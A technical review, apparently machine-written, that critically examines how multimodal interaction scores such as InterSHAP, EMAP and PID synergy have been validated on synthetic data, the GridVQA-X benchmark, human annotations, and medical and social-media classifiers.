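On data that required interaction, the late-fusion network did no better than guessing, and its InterSHAP score was near zero. The score therefore depends on the model and not just on the data. However, the network performed poorly even on the unique data, where it did not need to combine modalities, reaching an F1 of only 60.5. A late-fusion network that performed well would have been a better control.

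The intermediate-fusion network made many more mistakes than the early-fusion network but scored almost as high. This is correct, because the score measures interaction as a share of the total contribution. Suppose a network gives the right XOR answer a probability of 0.8, and 0.5 when one or both bits are masked. The second difference is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3, and neither modality contributes anything alone, so the share is 100%, the same as for a perfect XOR model.

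### Why the score falls with more modalities

Wenderoth and colleagues attributed the lower InterSHAP scores for three and four modalities mainly to how the label was defined and to the networks' lower performance.

The label is 1 if exactly one modality has a bit of 1. With two modalities this is XOR, and a single bit gives no information about the label. With four, the label is 1 for a quarter of all examples, but for three eighths of those where a given bit is 0 and one eighth of those where it is 1. Each modality alone is somewhat informative, so the task needs less interaction than with two.

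How much this lowers the score can be worked out for a perfect model. With three modalities, the interaction terms add up to 0.516 on average and the single-modality terms to −0.047, so InterSHAP is 0.516/0.563, or 91.7%. The last column gives the same calculation for a label that is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, which is how the paper's printed algorithm defines it:

| Modalities | F1 of the network | InterSHAP of the network | Perfect model, exactly one 1 | Perfect model, odd number of 1s |
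|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.4 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 79.2 | 88.8% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 76.4 | 64.1% | 87.5% | 66.7% |

The definition in the text explains most of the drop for three modalities but only about a third of the drop for four. Lower performance doesn't obviously explain the rest, because F1 fell mainly between two and three modalities, while InterSHAP fell mainly between three and four. The printed algorithm would explain the value for four modalities but not for three.

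The last column also shows a fault in the score. When the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, only the full set of bits gives any information about it. The model depends entirely on interaction, yet its score falls to 66.7%, as it did for the break-in alarm. Wenderoth and colleagues ran the exact labeling function through InterSHAP for two modalities. Doing the same for three and four would separate the effect of the label from the network's errors.

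### The untested middle of the scale

In the XOR experiments, InterSHAP is close to 0% when a model uses one modality and close to 100% when two modalities matter only in combination. Many different scores agree at these extremes, but most real models fall in between, where scores can differ. In the model with adjustable interaction $\lambda$, for instance, InterSHAP and the variance share both run from 0% to 100%, but at $\lambda = 0.25$ InterSHAP is 25% and the variance share is 10%.

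Experiments on XOR also don't show the problem of effects that cancel. In a perfect XOR model, the interaction raises the probability of the predicted class by 0.5 in every example. Because all the effects have the same sign, averaging them before taking absolute values doesn't change the result. If a model's effects have mixed signs, this averaging can reduce the measured interaction to zero.

The redundant and random datasets give intermediate scores, but there is no correct value to compare them with. A network can solve the redundant task with either modality or both. When Swift and colleagues validated their version of InterSHAP, they listed 30–50% as the expected result for redundant data and found a value in that range. Agreement with the earlier result of 38.6% suggests that the result is reproducible but doesn't show that it is accurate.

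Wenderoth and colleagues tested mixtures in their second set of artificial data, where labels depend on sums. The mixtures scored between the unique and the synergistic datasets, which is evidence that the score puts clearly different datasets in the right order. It is weak evidence that the score measures the amount of interaction, because one modality alone gave an F1 of 79 on the synergistic dataset, compared with 87.6 for both, and the redundant dataset scored 10.5%, higher than either mixture.

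Comparisons of training methods can depend on this part of the scale. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* uses rises of about 1.5 and 1.2 percentage points as evidence of stronger interaction. No XOR experiment shows whether a rise of that size corresponds to a proportional change in the model.

### GridVQA-X

GridVQA-X, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether explainers can tell apart two copies of the same network that were trained to answer questions in different ways.

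Each image is a grid of colored shapes. The questions ask how many objects of some kind there are, whether there are any, or which of two kinds is more common. Most also specify a location, as in "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" Here the red circle is a reference object, and a question can have up to three.

The developers generated two versions of the images:

- In the **spatial version**, the program adds objects of the right kind in the wrong places. If a question asks for blue pentagons left of the red circle and above a green square, the program places a blue pentagon that meets the first condition but not the second, and another that meets only the second. A model that ignores either reference object counts too many.
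- In the **shortcut version**, the number of blue pentagons in the whole image equals the correct answer. A model can count them all and ignore the words about location.

Counting every object of the right kind correctly answers all counting questions in the shortcut version but only 36% in the spatial version. In crowded grids with two reference objects, about 17% of answers are correct if one of the reference objects is ignored.

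The network was MDETR, which learns to link phrases to objects in an image. One copy learned from the spatial version and the other from the shortcut version. The shortcut model was 100% accurate on its own kind of data but 49% accurate on the spatial version. These are the results for counting questions in sparse grids from the spatial version:

| Question | Spatial model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
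| No location | 100% | 100% |
| One reference object | 100% | 36% |
| Two reference objects | 100% | 8% |
| Three reference objects | 100% | 14% |

This check is convincing because the two models answer in different ways. The shortcut model still recognizes and counts objects perfectly, and fails only when the location matters. A good explanation of one model should therefore not fit the other.

### Does word matching count as interaction?

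The developers report that EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, which they call a hallucination of synergy. They say this happens because the shortcut fails when either modality is missing, and EMAP wrongly counts this dependence on both as deep synergy.

However, matching words to objects is itself an interaction between modalities. Consider a model that counts all objects of the kind named in the question, wherever they are:

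| Question | Image with 4 pentagons and 1 circle | Image with 1 pentagon and 4 circles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pentagons? | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| How many circles? | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Neither the question nor the image alone changes the average answer, so both main effects are zero. All the variation comes from their combination, as in XOR. A score of 100% would be correct for this model even though it ignores location.

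The developers call the shortcut unimodal at one point and cross-modal elsewhere. Cross-modal is correct, because a model given only the question or only the image could not count the right objects.

The shortcut model's high score is therefore correct, but it shows that a high interaction score is not evidence of spatial reasoning.

The developers also misdescribe EMAP, which only compares a model with its additive approximation. In the main text they say that it finds the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes a model's classification. The appendix describes it correctly, so the error may be confined to the text, but they also explain the shortcut result as if EMAP removed one modality at a time.

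### Should the score rise with more reasoning steps?

For the spatial model, the developers require an interaction score to rise as the number of reference objects grows. For the shortcut model, they require it to stay the same. Both scores failed the first requirement on counting questions:

| Score | One reference object | Three reference objects |
|---|---|---|
| EMAP | 0.821 | 0.673 |
| InterSHAP | 0.921 | 0.629 |

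They conclude that the scores fail to capture synergy. This follows only if questions with more steps must produce more interaction, and there is no such rule. Suppose a question and an image each contain one random bit, and the answer is "yes" if the bits match. Now make the task harder by giving each of them three bits and requiring all three pairs to match:

| | One pair | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
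| Probability of "yes" from the question alone | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Probability of "yes" from the image alone | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Probability of "yes" from neither | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Interaction's share of the output | 100% | 100% |
| Synergy | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |

The harder task requires three comparisons instead of one, but neither the question nor the image alone helps predict the answer in either task. The interaction's share was already 100%, so it can't rise. Synergy falls because the answer is now usually "no", which leaves less uncertainty to resolve. A score that measured interaction perfectly would therefore fail the developers' test.

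A ceiling effect also affects the actual results. InterSHAP was already 0.921 with one reference object, so even a perfect measure of interaction could have risen only slightly.

The drops may have occurred because the answers became easier to guess. Each additional condition rules out more objects, so correct counts tend to be smaller. In sparse grids with three reference objects, the answer "1" is right 37.2% of the time. A model that always answers "1" is additive, so if the EMAP figure is the share of accuracy lost without interaction, a perfect model could lose at most about 63% of its accuracy on those questions, close to the reported 0.673.

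Results from LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker, general vision-language model, support the same conclusion. Its accuracy on these counting questions rose from 22% to 40% in sparse grids and from 6% to 30% in crowded ones as the number of reference objects increased from one to three. Questions with more reference objects are harder to reason about, so better reasoning is unlikely to explain the increase.

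Guessable answers could also lower InterSHAP. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 without any input, and the image alone doesn't change this. If the question alone doesn't help either, the interaction accounts for the whole rise from 0.1 to 1. If the question's three reference objects suggest a small number and raise the probability to 0.33, the interaction accounts for only 0.67 of the 0.9 rise, or 74%. InterSHAP would be right to fall, because the question alone now gives some information about the answer. Repeating the measurement with every count equally common at every depth would test this explanation.

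### How the region-level explainers did

The developers also tested DIME, MultiViz and MultiSHAP, which produce heatmaps. They measured how much of each heatmap's total weight fell on the correct objects, and how well the highlighted area overlapped with them. The averages below give equal weight to every type of question and both grid densities:

| Explainer | Weight on correct objects, spatial model | Weight on correct objects, shortcut model | Overlap, spatial model |
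|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 28% | 27% | 21% |
| MultiViz | 44% | 42% | 5% |
| MultiSHAP | 56% | 64% | 51% |

(The developers' text gives 62% and 69% for MultiSHAP, which doesn't match these averages of their detailed results but has the same order.)

DIME spread its highlights widely, and MultiViz produced scattered fragments that hardly overlapped with any object. MultiSHAP located objects much better, but it highlighted every object of the right color and shape, even those in the wrong place. The researchers conclude that MultiSHAP works as an object detector and can't show that a model applied the spatial condition. They also argue that it inherently favors the shortcut model.

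The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the table compares the models on different images. The spatial version contains extra blue pentagons in the wrong places. Counting questions in the shortcut version have no such extras, so an explainer that highlights every blue pentagon gets a perfect score. MultiSHAP could therefore produce the same kind of heatmap for both models and still score higher on the shortcut model. A fair comparison would use the same images for both. The developers included a setting that runs the shortcut model on the spatial images, and its results are the ones to use for telling the models apart.

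MultiSHAP may also be right to highlight objects in the wrong place. Its printed algorithm hides each part of the image about half the time, so the red circle is often missing. Without it, the question "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" has no correct answer, and the spatial model may well count all the pentagons. MultiSHAP would then correctly report how the model behaves on incomplete images, but the user wants to know how it behaves on the complete image and would learn little about that from the result.

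Scores for different question types are also hard to compare. All three explainers put less weight on the correct objects for questions about whether an object exists than for questions that ask for a count. A question about existence can depend on a single small object. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would put little of its weight there, so the score partly reflects the size of the correct area. Subtracting the score of a uniform heatmap would correct for this.

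Despite these reservations, GridVQA-X provides good evidence against relying on DIME or MultiViz to detect this shortcut. Each method gave nearly the same results for two models that behave very differently, and these results overlapped poorly with the correct objects even for the model that answered everything correctly.

### What a decisive test would vary

A decisive test of an interaction score would vary the amount of interaction in a model by known steps and hold everything else fixed. Training a network on a graded dataset isn't enough, because the network may not learn the intended amount.

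A simple way around this is to build the model from two parts. Let $A$ be an additive model, such as the sum of a text network's output and an image network's output. Let $B$ be a network that has learned XOR from the two modalities, with any remaining single-modality effects subtracted. Their combination is

$$f = A + cB$$

The second difference of a sum is the sum of the second differences, and the second difference of $A$ is zero. The interaction effect of $f$ is therefore exactly $c$ times the interaction effect of $B$, and the single-modality effects do not depend on $c$. Researchers could use large trained networks for both $A$ and $B$ and still know how the interaction changes with $c$.

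For example, let two independent inputs be −1 or +1 with equal probability, with $A = x_1 + x_2$ and $B = x_1x_2$. If masking replaces an input with its average, the correct values are:

| $c$ | InterSHAP, per example | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 89% |

A score that claims to measure either quantity should reproduce the corresponding column and not merely rise with $c$. The test should then do the following:

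- Change the size of $A$ while $c$ stays fixed, to see how the score responds to single-modality effects.
- Include interactions that raise the predicted class's probability in some examples and lower it in others.
- Repeat the measurements with different masking methods, output scales and random seeds.
- Change the number of reasoning steps while the interaction effect and the distribution of answers stay fixed. The score should not move.

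Of the several studies that come close to such an experiment, the nearest is *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which deals with interactions between individual features, not modalities. Its artificial data had five independent features, and the label was a weighted sum of the products of all ten feature pairs, with weights from 10 down to 1. A second dataset used minimums and maximums instead of products. The paper compared each method's ranking of the interactions with the true ranking. The Shapley interaction index, on which InterSHAP is based, and the paper's own method were among the best.

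This is good evidence that the index can rank interactions of different strengths within one model. It doesn't show that scores are comparable between models, or that doubling an interaction's coefficient doubles its value, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. InterSHAP also adds steps that the test doesn't cover, such as averaging over examples and dividing by the total.

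Yang and colleagues varied synergy in seven steps, but only to test PID estimators. In *To Align or Not to Align*, Fang, Zhang and Chan varied artificial data from fully redundant to fully unique. They wanted to know when it helps to make the representations of two modalities more similar, so they did not vary synergy or test an interaction score.

*SynIB* (2026) has suitable data for a more realistic version of the test. It takes recordings of actors expressing emotions, replaces the audio in a chosen fraction of the clips with speech that conveys a contradictory emotion, and relabels those clips as ironic. The paper uses this data to compare training methods. Training networks at several fractions and scoring each one would show whether a score rises as more clips require combining video and sound. But the fraction describes the data, not the model, so this could only supplement a test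 in which the model's own interaction effect is known.

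## Comparison with human judgments

Nobody knows the true amounts of redundancy, uniqueness and synergy in real photographs, videos and captions, so researchers have used human judgments as a reference. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of collecting these judgments.

### Three annotation designs

They took 50 examples from each of five datasets. VQA 2.0 and CLEVR contain questions about images, while the other three contain video clips and ask about sentiment (MOSEI), humor (UR-FUNNY) and sarcasm (MUStARD). The designs were:

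- **Partial labels.** One annotator labels an example from the first modality, another from the second, and a third from both.
- **Counterfactual labels.** An annotator labels an example from one modality, then sees the other as well and says whether the answer changes. Half of the annotators start with the first modality and half with the second.
- **Direct ratings.** Annotators see both modalities and the correct label. They rate redundancy, the two kinds of uniqueness, and synergy from 0 to 5. For synergy, they rate how far the two modalities together enable a prediction that neither would enable alone.

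Three people gave partial labels, six gave counterfactual labels and three gave direct ratings. (An appendix puts the total at 18, but its own list adds up to 12.)

The partial labels were less independent than the design suggests. The same three people labeled every example from the first modality, then from the second, then from both. Liang and colleagues then combined one person's label for the first modality with another's for the second and the third person's for both. When the annotators labeled both modalities together, they had already seen each one separately and could remember it.

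Hindsight is a problem for direct ratings because raters who know the answer have to imagine what they would have concluded from less information. *EmoMM* (2026), an emotion recognition benchmark, avoids this by having annotators label each modality separately. They finish one modality for all 2,000 video clips before starting the next, so they never judge the same clip's words, sound and picture in a row.

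### How well the annotators agreed

Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Annotators also rated their confidence from 0 to 5:

| Design | Judgment | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial labels | First modality | 0.53 | 2.96 |
| | Second modality | 0.73 | 2.17 |
| | Both | 0.72 | 4.68 |
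| Counterfactual labels | First modality | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| | After adding the second | 0.69 | 4.31 |
| | Second modality | 0.52 | 2.33 |
| | After adding the first | 0.70 | 4.53 |
| Direct ratings | Redundancy | 0.43 | 4.51 |
| | Unique to first | 0.47 | 4.38 |
| | Unique to second | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| | Synergy | 0.49 | 4.48 |

In this study, counterfactual labels produced lower agreement than partial labels in every comparable condition, and lower confidence in all but one. The researchers nonetheless conclude that counterfactual labels produce higher agreement and confidence, and recommend them for subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm.

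The agreement of 0.49 on synergy also overstates how consistently annotators rated examples within single datasets. The reported values there are −0.07 for MOSEI, −0.03 for UR-FUNNY, −0.04 for MUStARD and −0.04 for the image questions. No average of these is close to 0.49, so the overall figure probably pools all the examples. Pooling raises alpha when annotators agree that image questions differ from videos. If every annotator gave each image question a 5 and each video a random whole number from 0 to 4, alpha would be about 0.64 with two question datasets and three video datasets of equal size.

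For the image questions, an alpha near zero may not indicate disagreement, because the average synergy rating for VQA 2.0 was 4.97 out of 5 and alpha is uninformative when ratings hardly vary. However, the paper also reports that one annotator consistently considered visual uniqueness dominant, reasoning that the image supplies the answer and the question only selects the relevant part. That doesn't fit the published averages, which are zero for both kinds of uniqueness.

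Annotators of the videos disagreed about whether humor or sarcasm was present in the words alone or only in the words and their delivery together. Agreement on synergy was 0.13 for clips that contained humor or sarcasm and −0.10 for clips that didn't, where it is hard to say which modality shows the absence.

### Converting labels into information

Liang and colleagues convert partial and counterfactual labels, which are answers, into amounts of information. They treat the answer from the first modality as one input, the answer from the second as the other, and the answer from both as the target. They then count how often each combination occurs and apply Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, using the same kind of search as the CVX estimator. They don't need clustering because most of the tasks have only a few possible answers.

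The result depends on how much information people's single-modality answers contain about their final answers, which can be much less than the inputs contain. In an XOR task, someone who sees only one bit can't know the answer and might always say "yes". Both single-modality answers are then constant and carry no information, so the conversion gives 0 bits of synergy for a task that has 1 bit. Liang and colleagues expected synergy to be high whenever both single-modality answers are far from the final answer, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

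The published values also can't all be in bits. Annotators answered every CLEVR question yes or no, so the components can add up to at most 1 bit. The published values add up to 5.52 for partial labels and 5.08 for counterfactual labels. Liang and colleagues may have rescaled them to resemble the ratings, but they don't report doing so.

The largest component is more consistent across the designs:

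| Dataset | Direct ratings | Partial labels | Counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | Synergy | Synergy | Synergy |
| CLEVR | Synergy | Synergy | Synergy |
| MOSEI | Redundancy | Unique to first | Redundancy |
| UR-FUNNY | Unique to first | Unique to first and synergy (tied) | Unique to first |
| MUStARD | Unique to first | Unique to first | Unique to first |

The paper is unclear about which modality is "first" in the video datasets. The text names language, but the rating form and the results list video first.

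### PID estimates against human ratings

In the companion paper, which introduced CVX and BATCH, Liang and colleagues compared their estimates with direct ratings. They used CVX for the first three datasets below and BATCH for the others. The ratings were on a scale from 0 to 5, not in units of information, so they rescaled each dataset's ratings to have the same total as the estimates. The comparison therefore tests only how the total is divided among the components. AV-MNIST pairs images of digits with recordings of spoken digits.

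| Dataset | Source | Redundancy | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | Estimate | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| | Human | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| VQA 2.0 | Estimate | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 |
| | Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.58 |
| CLEVR | Estimate | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 |
| | Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.19 |
| MOSEI | Estimate | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | Human | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
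| UR-FUNNY | Estimate | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| | Human | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MUStARD | Estimate | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| | Human | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The largest component in the human ratings matches the largest in BATCH's estimates for three of the six datasets. Liang and colleagues report four matches, including MOSEI, but on MOSEI people rated redundancy highest, while BATCH's largest estimate was for the uniqueness of the first modality. Choosing one of the four components at random for each dataset would produce at least three matches about 17% of the time.

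Two of the three matches are on the image-question datasets, where high synergy ratings are almost inevitable because people need the question to know what to answer and the image to do more than guess. CVX and BATCH both rank synergy first on these datasets, so the match with human ratings doesn't resolve their disagreement over how large synergy's share is.

Liang and colleagues say that synergy, the largest estimated component for humor and sarcasm, came second in the human ratings. For sarcasm, this ranking seems to depend on an error. The human values for MUStARD add up to 0.50 instead of 0.46, and rescaling the averages from the annotation study gives 0.13 for synergy, not 0.16, which would put it third, just behind redundancy.

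The same calculation reproduces all the other human values for the three video datasets, so both papers evidently used the same ratings. But the companion paper reports agreement of 0.72 for redundancy, 0.68 and 0.70 for the unique parts, and 0.72 for synergy, well above the 0.43 to 0.54 in the annotation study. It also reports 50 examples per dataset in the main text and 10 in the appendix. Neither paper explains these differences.

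### Comparisons for individual examples

An estimator's average over a dataset can match the human average even if the estimator is wrong about most examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks (ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench). They first kept only questions that people could answer with everything visible. Annotators then determined whether each question required the image, required the text, could be answered with either one, or required both together.

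Zhang and colleagues used these labels to test LSMI, Yang and colleagues' estimator for single examples. Its largest component matched the human category for 34.6% of questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight, was 20.5%, below the 23.9% for guessing. LSMI's higher accuracy may therefore come from favoring common categories. LSMI performed poorly, but this result doesn't test PID in general, because LSMI uses its own definition and its results can change with the scale of the features.

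Methods that test how a group of models answers when inputs are hidden came closer to the human labels. The best existing one reached 55.8%, and Zhang and colleagues' method, which combines such answers with LSMI, reached 61.3%. These methods have a different weakness. If the models read diagrams badly, a question can seem to require both inputs when a person would need only the diagram. Human labels also depend on what the labeler knows. Someone who has never learned the state capitals can't answer the Wyoming question from either the map or the text.

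Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, had three people label 300 posts from each of two misinformation datasets as biased toward the image, biased toward the text, or balanced. They compared these labels with the results of three automatic methods, based on Shapley values, the flow of information through a model, and estimated causal effects. Individually, the methods matched the human labels on 49% to 72% of posts. People called about 75% of the posts balanced, so always answering "balanced" would have matched their labels more often than any of the three methods did.

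A vote among the three methods did better, at 79% and 83%, but replacing one of the models used lowered the 83% to as little as 60%. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence about synergy, because "balanced" covers both posts where either modality is enough and posts that require the two together.

### What human ratings can't show about a model

Agreement between PID estimates and human ratings supports the claim that the components correspond to something people recognize in the data, but it doesn't show how any particular model reaches its output. Liang and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on artificial data designed to be synergistic, then estimated the components again with each model's predictions as the target. Synergy ranged from 0.08 to 0.33 bits across the models, although human ratings of the dataset would have been the same for all ten.

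Sarcasm can illustrate how people and a model differ. Listeners recognize a sarcastic "Great job" because the tone contradicts the words. Suppose a dataset contains friendly and unfriendly remarks in friendly and unfriendly tones, all four combinations are equally common, and a remark is sarcastic exactly when its words and tone conflict. One modality is the transcript, and the other is the video, with the sound filtered to preserve the tone but make the words unintelligible. Suppose also that one actor speaks 90% of the sarcastic lines and another speaks 90% of the sincere ones.

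Annotators who pay attention only to words and tone need both modalities. A model could instead recognize the actor's face and be right 90% of the time without the transcript. In bits, the components are:

| What is measured | Unique to video | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Information from words and tone about the true label | 0 | 1 |
| Information from words, tone and face about the true label | 0.53 | 0.47 |
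| Information from words, tone and face about the model's prediction | 1 | 0 |

Redundancy and the information unique to the transcript are zero in every row. The annotators would be right to rate synergy highest, and a perfect estimator would also find synergy in the data, but the model has none.

In real recordings, people often don't need both modalities either. Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025), in *MuSaG*, collected 214 statements from German satirical television shows. Three people labeled each statement from the video with sound, and others judged only the transcript, the sound or the silent video. No annotator judged the same statement in more than one form. On the 155 statements where the first three people agreed unanimously, the F1 scores were:

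| Input | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Sound | 87.9 | 66.8 |
| Silent video | 68.6 | 59.1 |

People scored only 1.8 points higher when listening than when reading, even though the recording contains the words as well as the tone. The shows' sarcasm is therefore mostly recognizable from the text. The text model scored close to human readers, though it may have used different clues. The best audio model scored far below human listeners.

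Adding modalities doesn't always help a model. On another sarcasm dataset, MCSD, Qwen2.5-Omni had an F1 of 58.4 with transcripts alone and 56.3 with sound and video added, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025). People can often manage with one modality on tasks other than sarcasm detection, too. In *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (2024), four people each judged 197 questions about television clips. None of the questions they all agreed on required both the video and the subtitles.

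A model can also need more modalities than people do. Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Text Takes Over*, studied two datasets of video clips labeled with the speaker's intention, such as thanking or joking. Annotators marked the smallest set of modalities sufficient for each clip, with an agreement of 85.7%. The researchers then masked the inputs of a trained model for each dataset to find the smallest set that gave the right answer:

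| Dataset | Judged by | Text alone is enough | Text, sound and video are all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIntRec | People | 82.5% | 5.0% |
| | Model | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| MIntRec2.0 | People | 80.6% | 7.6% |
| | Model | 57.9% | 28.4% |

The models may have needed sound and video to compensate for a poor understanding of the text. But when no set of modalities produced the right answer, Mullick and colleagues chose the set that gave that answer the highest probability, so the last column also includes clips that the models never classified correctly.

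## Measurements in classifiers trained on real data

Researchers have no correct interaction score to check against when a classifier is trained on real data, but they can still test whether its accuracy depends on interaction between modalities, as Hessel and Lee did in 2020.

### Hessel and Lee's seven tasks

They started with two datasets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and GQA, whose designers had balanced the questions so that models would need both inputs. The model was LXMERT, a pretrained network that processes the image and the question together. These are its accuracies before and after EMAP removed the interaction effects:

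| Dataset | LXMERT | LXMERT under EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Replacing LXMERT's predictions with their additive projection (EMAP) removed 64% of its accuracy advantage over always giving the most common answer on VQA 2.0, and 46% on GQA. Models that read only the question reach 44.3% accuracy on the full VQA 2.0 test set and 41.1% on the full GQA test set, so the additive part of LXMERT was no more accurate than a model that uses the text alone.

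The seven main tasks used social media posts that nobody had balanced:

- Three tasks with 1,300 Instagram posts ask for the poster's intent and for two kinds of relationship between image and caption.
- One task with 3,900 tweets asks how the image relates to the text.
- Two tasks ask for the sentiment of tweets, with 600 and 4,000 examples.
- One task with 87,200 Reddit posts asks which of two posts was more popular.

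Removing the interactions clearly reduced performance only on the task about how a tweet's image relates to its text, where F1 fell by 2.4 points. On the other six tasks, the model and its additive approximation agreed on more than 95% of examples. Those six include the two Instagram tasks about how an image relates to its caption, even though such tasks seem to require comparing the two.

Hessel and Lee recommended that researchers report the EMAP result of their best model next to the accuracy of single-modality models. Later researchers have instead mostly measured interaction in a model's output, even if it doesn't affect accuracy, or changed the training to produce more of it.

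### Single-cell data and hospital records

Wenderoth and colleagues applied four scores to two medical datasets. The first is the RNA and protein measurements for identifying types of blood cell. The second, MIMIC-III, contains 36,212 intensive care records. Its first modality is 12 measurements taken every hour for a day, and its second is five fixed facts such as age. The tasks are to predict whether a patient's diagnosis belongs to a certain group and which of six mortality categories the patient falls into.

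For the hospital data, they compared a simple baseline with MVAE, a more sophisticated model that merges the two modalities into a shared probability distribution:

| Task | Model | InterSHAP | PID synergy | F1 points lost under EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | Early fusion | 1.9% | 0.08 | 0 |
| | Intermediate fusion | 1.5% | 0.08 | 0 |
| | Late fusion | 0.4% | 0.06 | 0 |
| Diagnosis group | Baseline | 1.2% | 0.06 | 0 |
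| | MVAE | 6.8% | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Mortality | Baseline | 11.0% | 0.10 | −0.8 |
| | MVAE | 12.3% | 0.11 | 0.9 |

MVAE has the higher InterSHAP score in both hospital tasks, although a caption in the paper incorrectly reverses this. For the mortality baseline, interaction made up 11.0% of the output, but the model performed slightly better without the interaction.

The late-fusion network's score of 0.4% may not reflect any interaction in the logits. The network joins its two branches just before the output layer, so if that layer is linear, the logits are additive and the whole 0.4% comes from converting them to probabilities.

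InterSHAP and PID rank the four hospital models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is some evidence that the two scores respond to the same thing. But the three highest PID values are only 0.01 apart, which is also their standard deviation across training runs, so their order could easily have been different.

For the cell data, the early-fusion network's low overall score hides large differences between cell types. The table shows how much each modality alone and the interaction raised the probability of the predicted type:

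| Predicted type | Cells in the dataset | RNA alone | Protein alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cell progenitor | 97 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Monocyte progenitor | 363 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Neutrophil progenitor | 3,121 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Erythrocyte progenitor | 3,551 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0 |

The two rare cell types show more interaction than the two common ones, but interaction dominates only for B-cell progenitors. For monocyte progenitors, the other rare type, it contributes 13% of the increase, and RNA alone contributes five times as much. Wenderoth and colleagues conclude more broadly that predictions for the smaller classes depend largely on interaction. If the test set contains a proportional share of the B-cell progenitors, it has about 15 of them.

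Part of the B-cell result also comes from the probability scale. Without any input, the network gives this type a probability of only 0.007, and this close to zero, two pieces of evidence that add up in log-odds look like a strong interaction. The averages in the table imply that RNA and protein would raise the probability to about 0.15 if their effects only added up in log-odds. The actual value is 0.53, so an interaction remains, but its share falls from 87% on the probability scale to roughly 37% on the log-odds scale.

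### Survival of brain tumor patients

Swift and colleagues asked whether models that predict survival from tissue images and gene expression get their accuracy from interaction. They compared four ways of combining the two modalities, using data from 575 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor. Concordance is the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by survival time, so guessing gives 0.5.

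| Network | How it combines the modalities | Concordance | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Joins their features into one list | 0.636 | 4.82% |
| Cross-attention | Uses each modality to select features of the other | 0.814 | 3.03% |
| Bilinear | Multiplies their features | 0.819 | 3.72% |
| Gated | Weights the modalities for each patient | 0.807 | 4.45% |

They conclude that better models have equal or lower interaction and gain from adding up complementary signals, not from synergy.

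The evidence for an inverse relationship is weak. The rank correlation between concordance and InterSHAP is −0.80, but four values in random order would give a correlation at least this negative one time in six. Three of the four networks also have almost the same concordance, so the comparison is mainly between those three and the one with the lowest concordance. That network may have been poorly tuned, since a more careful cross-validation procedure raised its concordance to 0.71. InterSHAP is also a share, so it may have fallen only because the single-modality effects grew.

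The claim that the signals combine mostly by addition is better supported. In all four networks, tissue images contributed 37–44% of the output, gene expression 52–60% and interaction 3–5%. Even if the printed formulas give only half the true interaction, its share would stay below 10%.

The bilinear network multiplies features, but this doesn't guarantee a large interaction effect. Swift and colleagues consider the network especially convincing because, they argue, multiplication prevents it from suppressing interaction. Yet a multiplying network is nearly additive whenever its features vary little compared with their averages. Suppose a network multiplies two features, one from each modality, that both average 10, and a patient has 11 for each. If masked features are replaced by their averages, the output is 100 with neither modality, 110 with either one and 121 with both. Each modality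 alone adds 10 and the interaction adds 1, so InterSHAP is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The encoders, the networks that first turn each modality into features, each receive only one modality, so they can't have absorbed interactions between modalities, although Swift and colleagues suggest they may have. But an encoder can discard details that an interaction depends on. Swift and colleagues used an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and averaged its features over all patches of a tissue slide, which could easily remove the signal from a small but informative region. The low scores therefore measure interaction in these models, not in the biology of the tumors.

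They don't directly test whether the interactions improve the predictions. EMAP could test this by replacing each log-risk with its additive approximation and recalculating the concordance. For 115 test patients, it needs 13,225 runs per network. Swift and colleagues completed 2,300 runs in about three minutes, so this would take less than 20 minutes per network.

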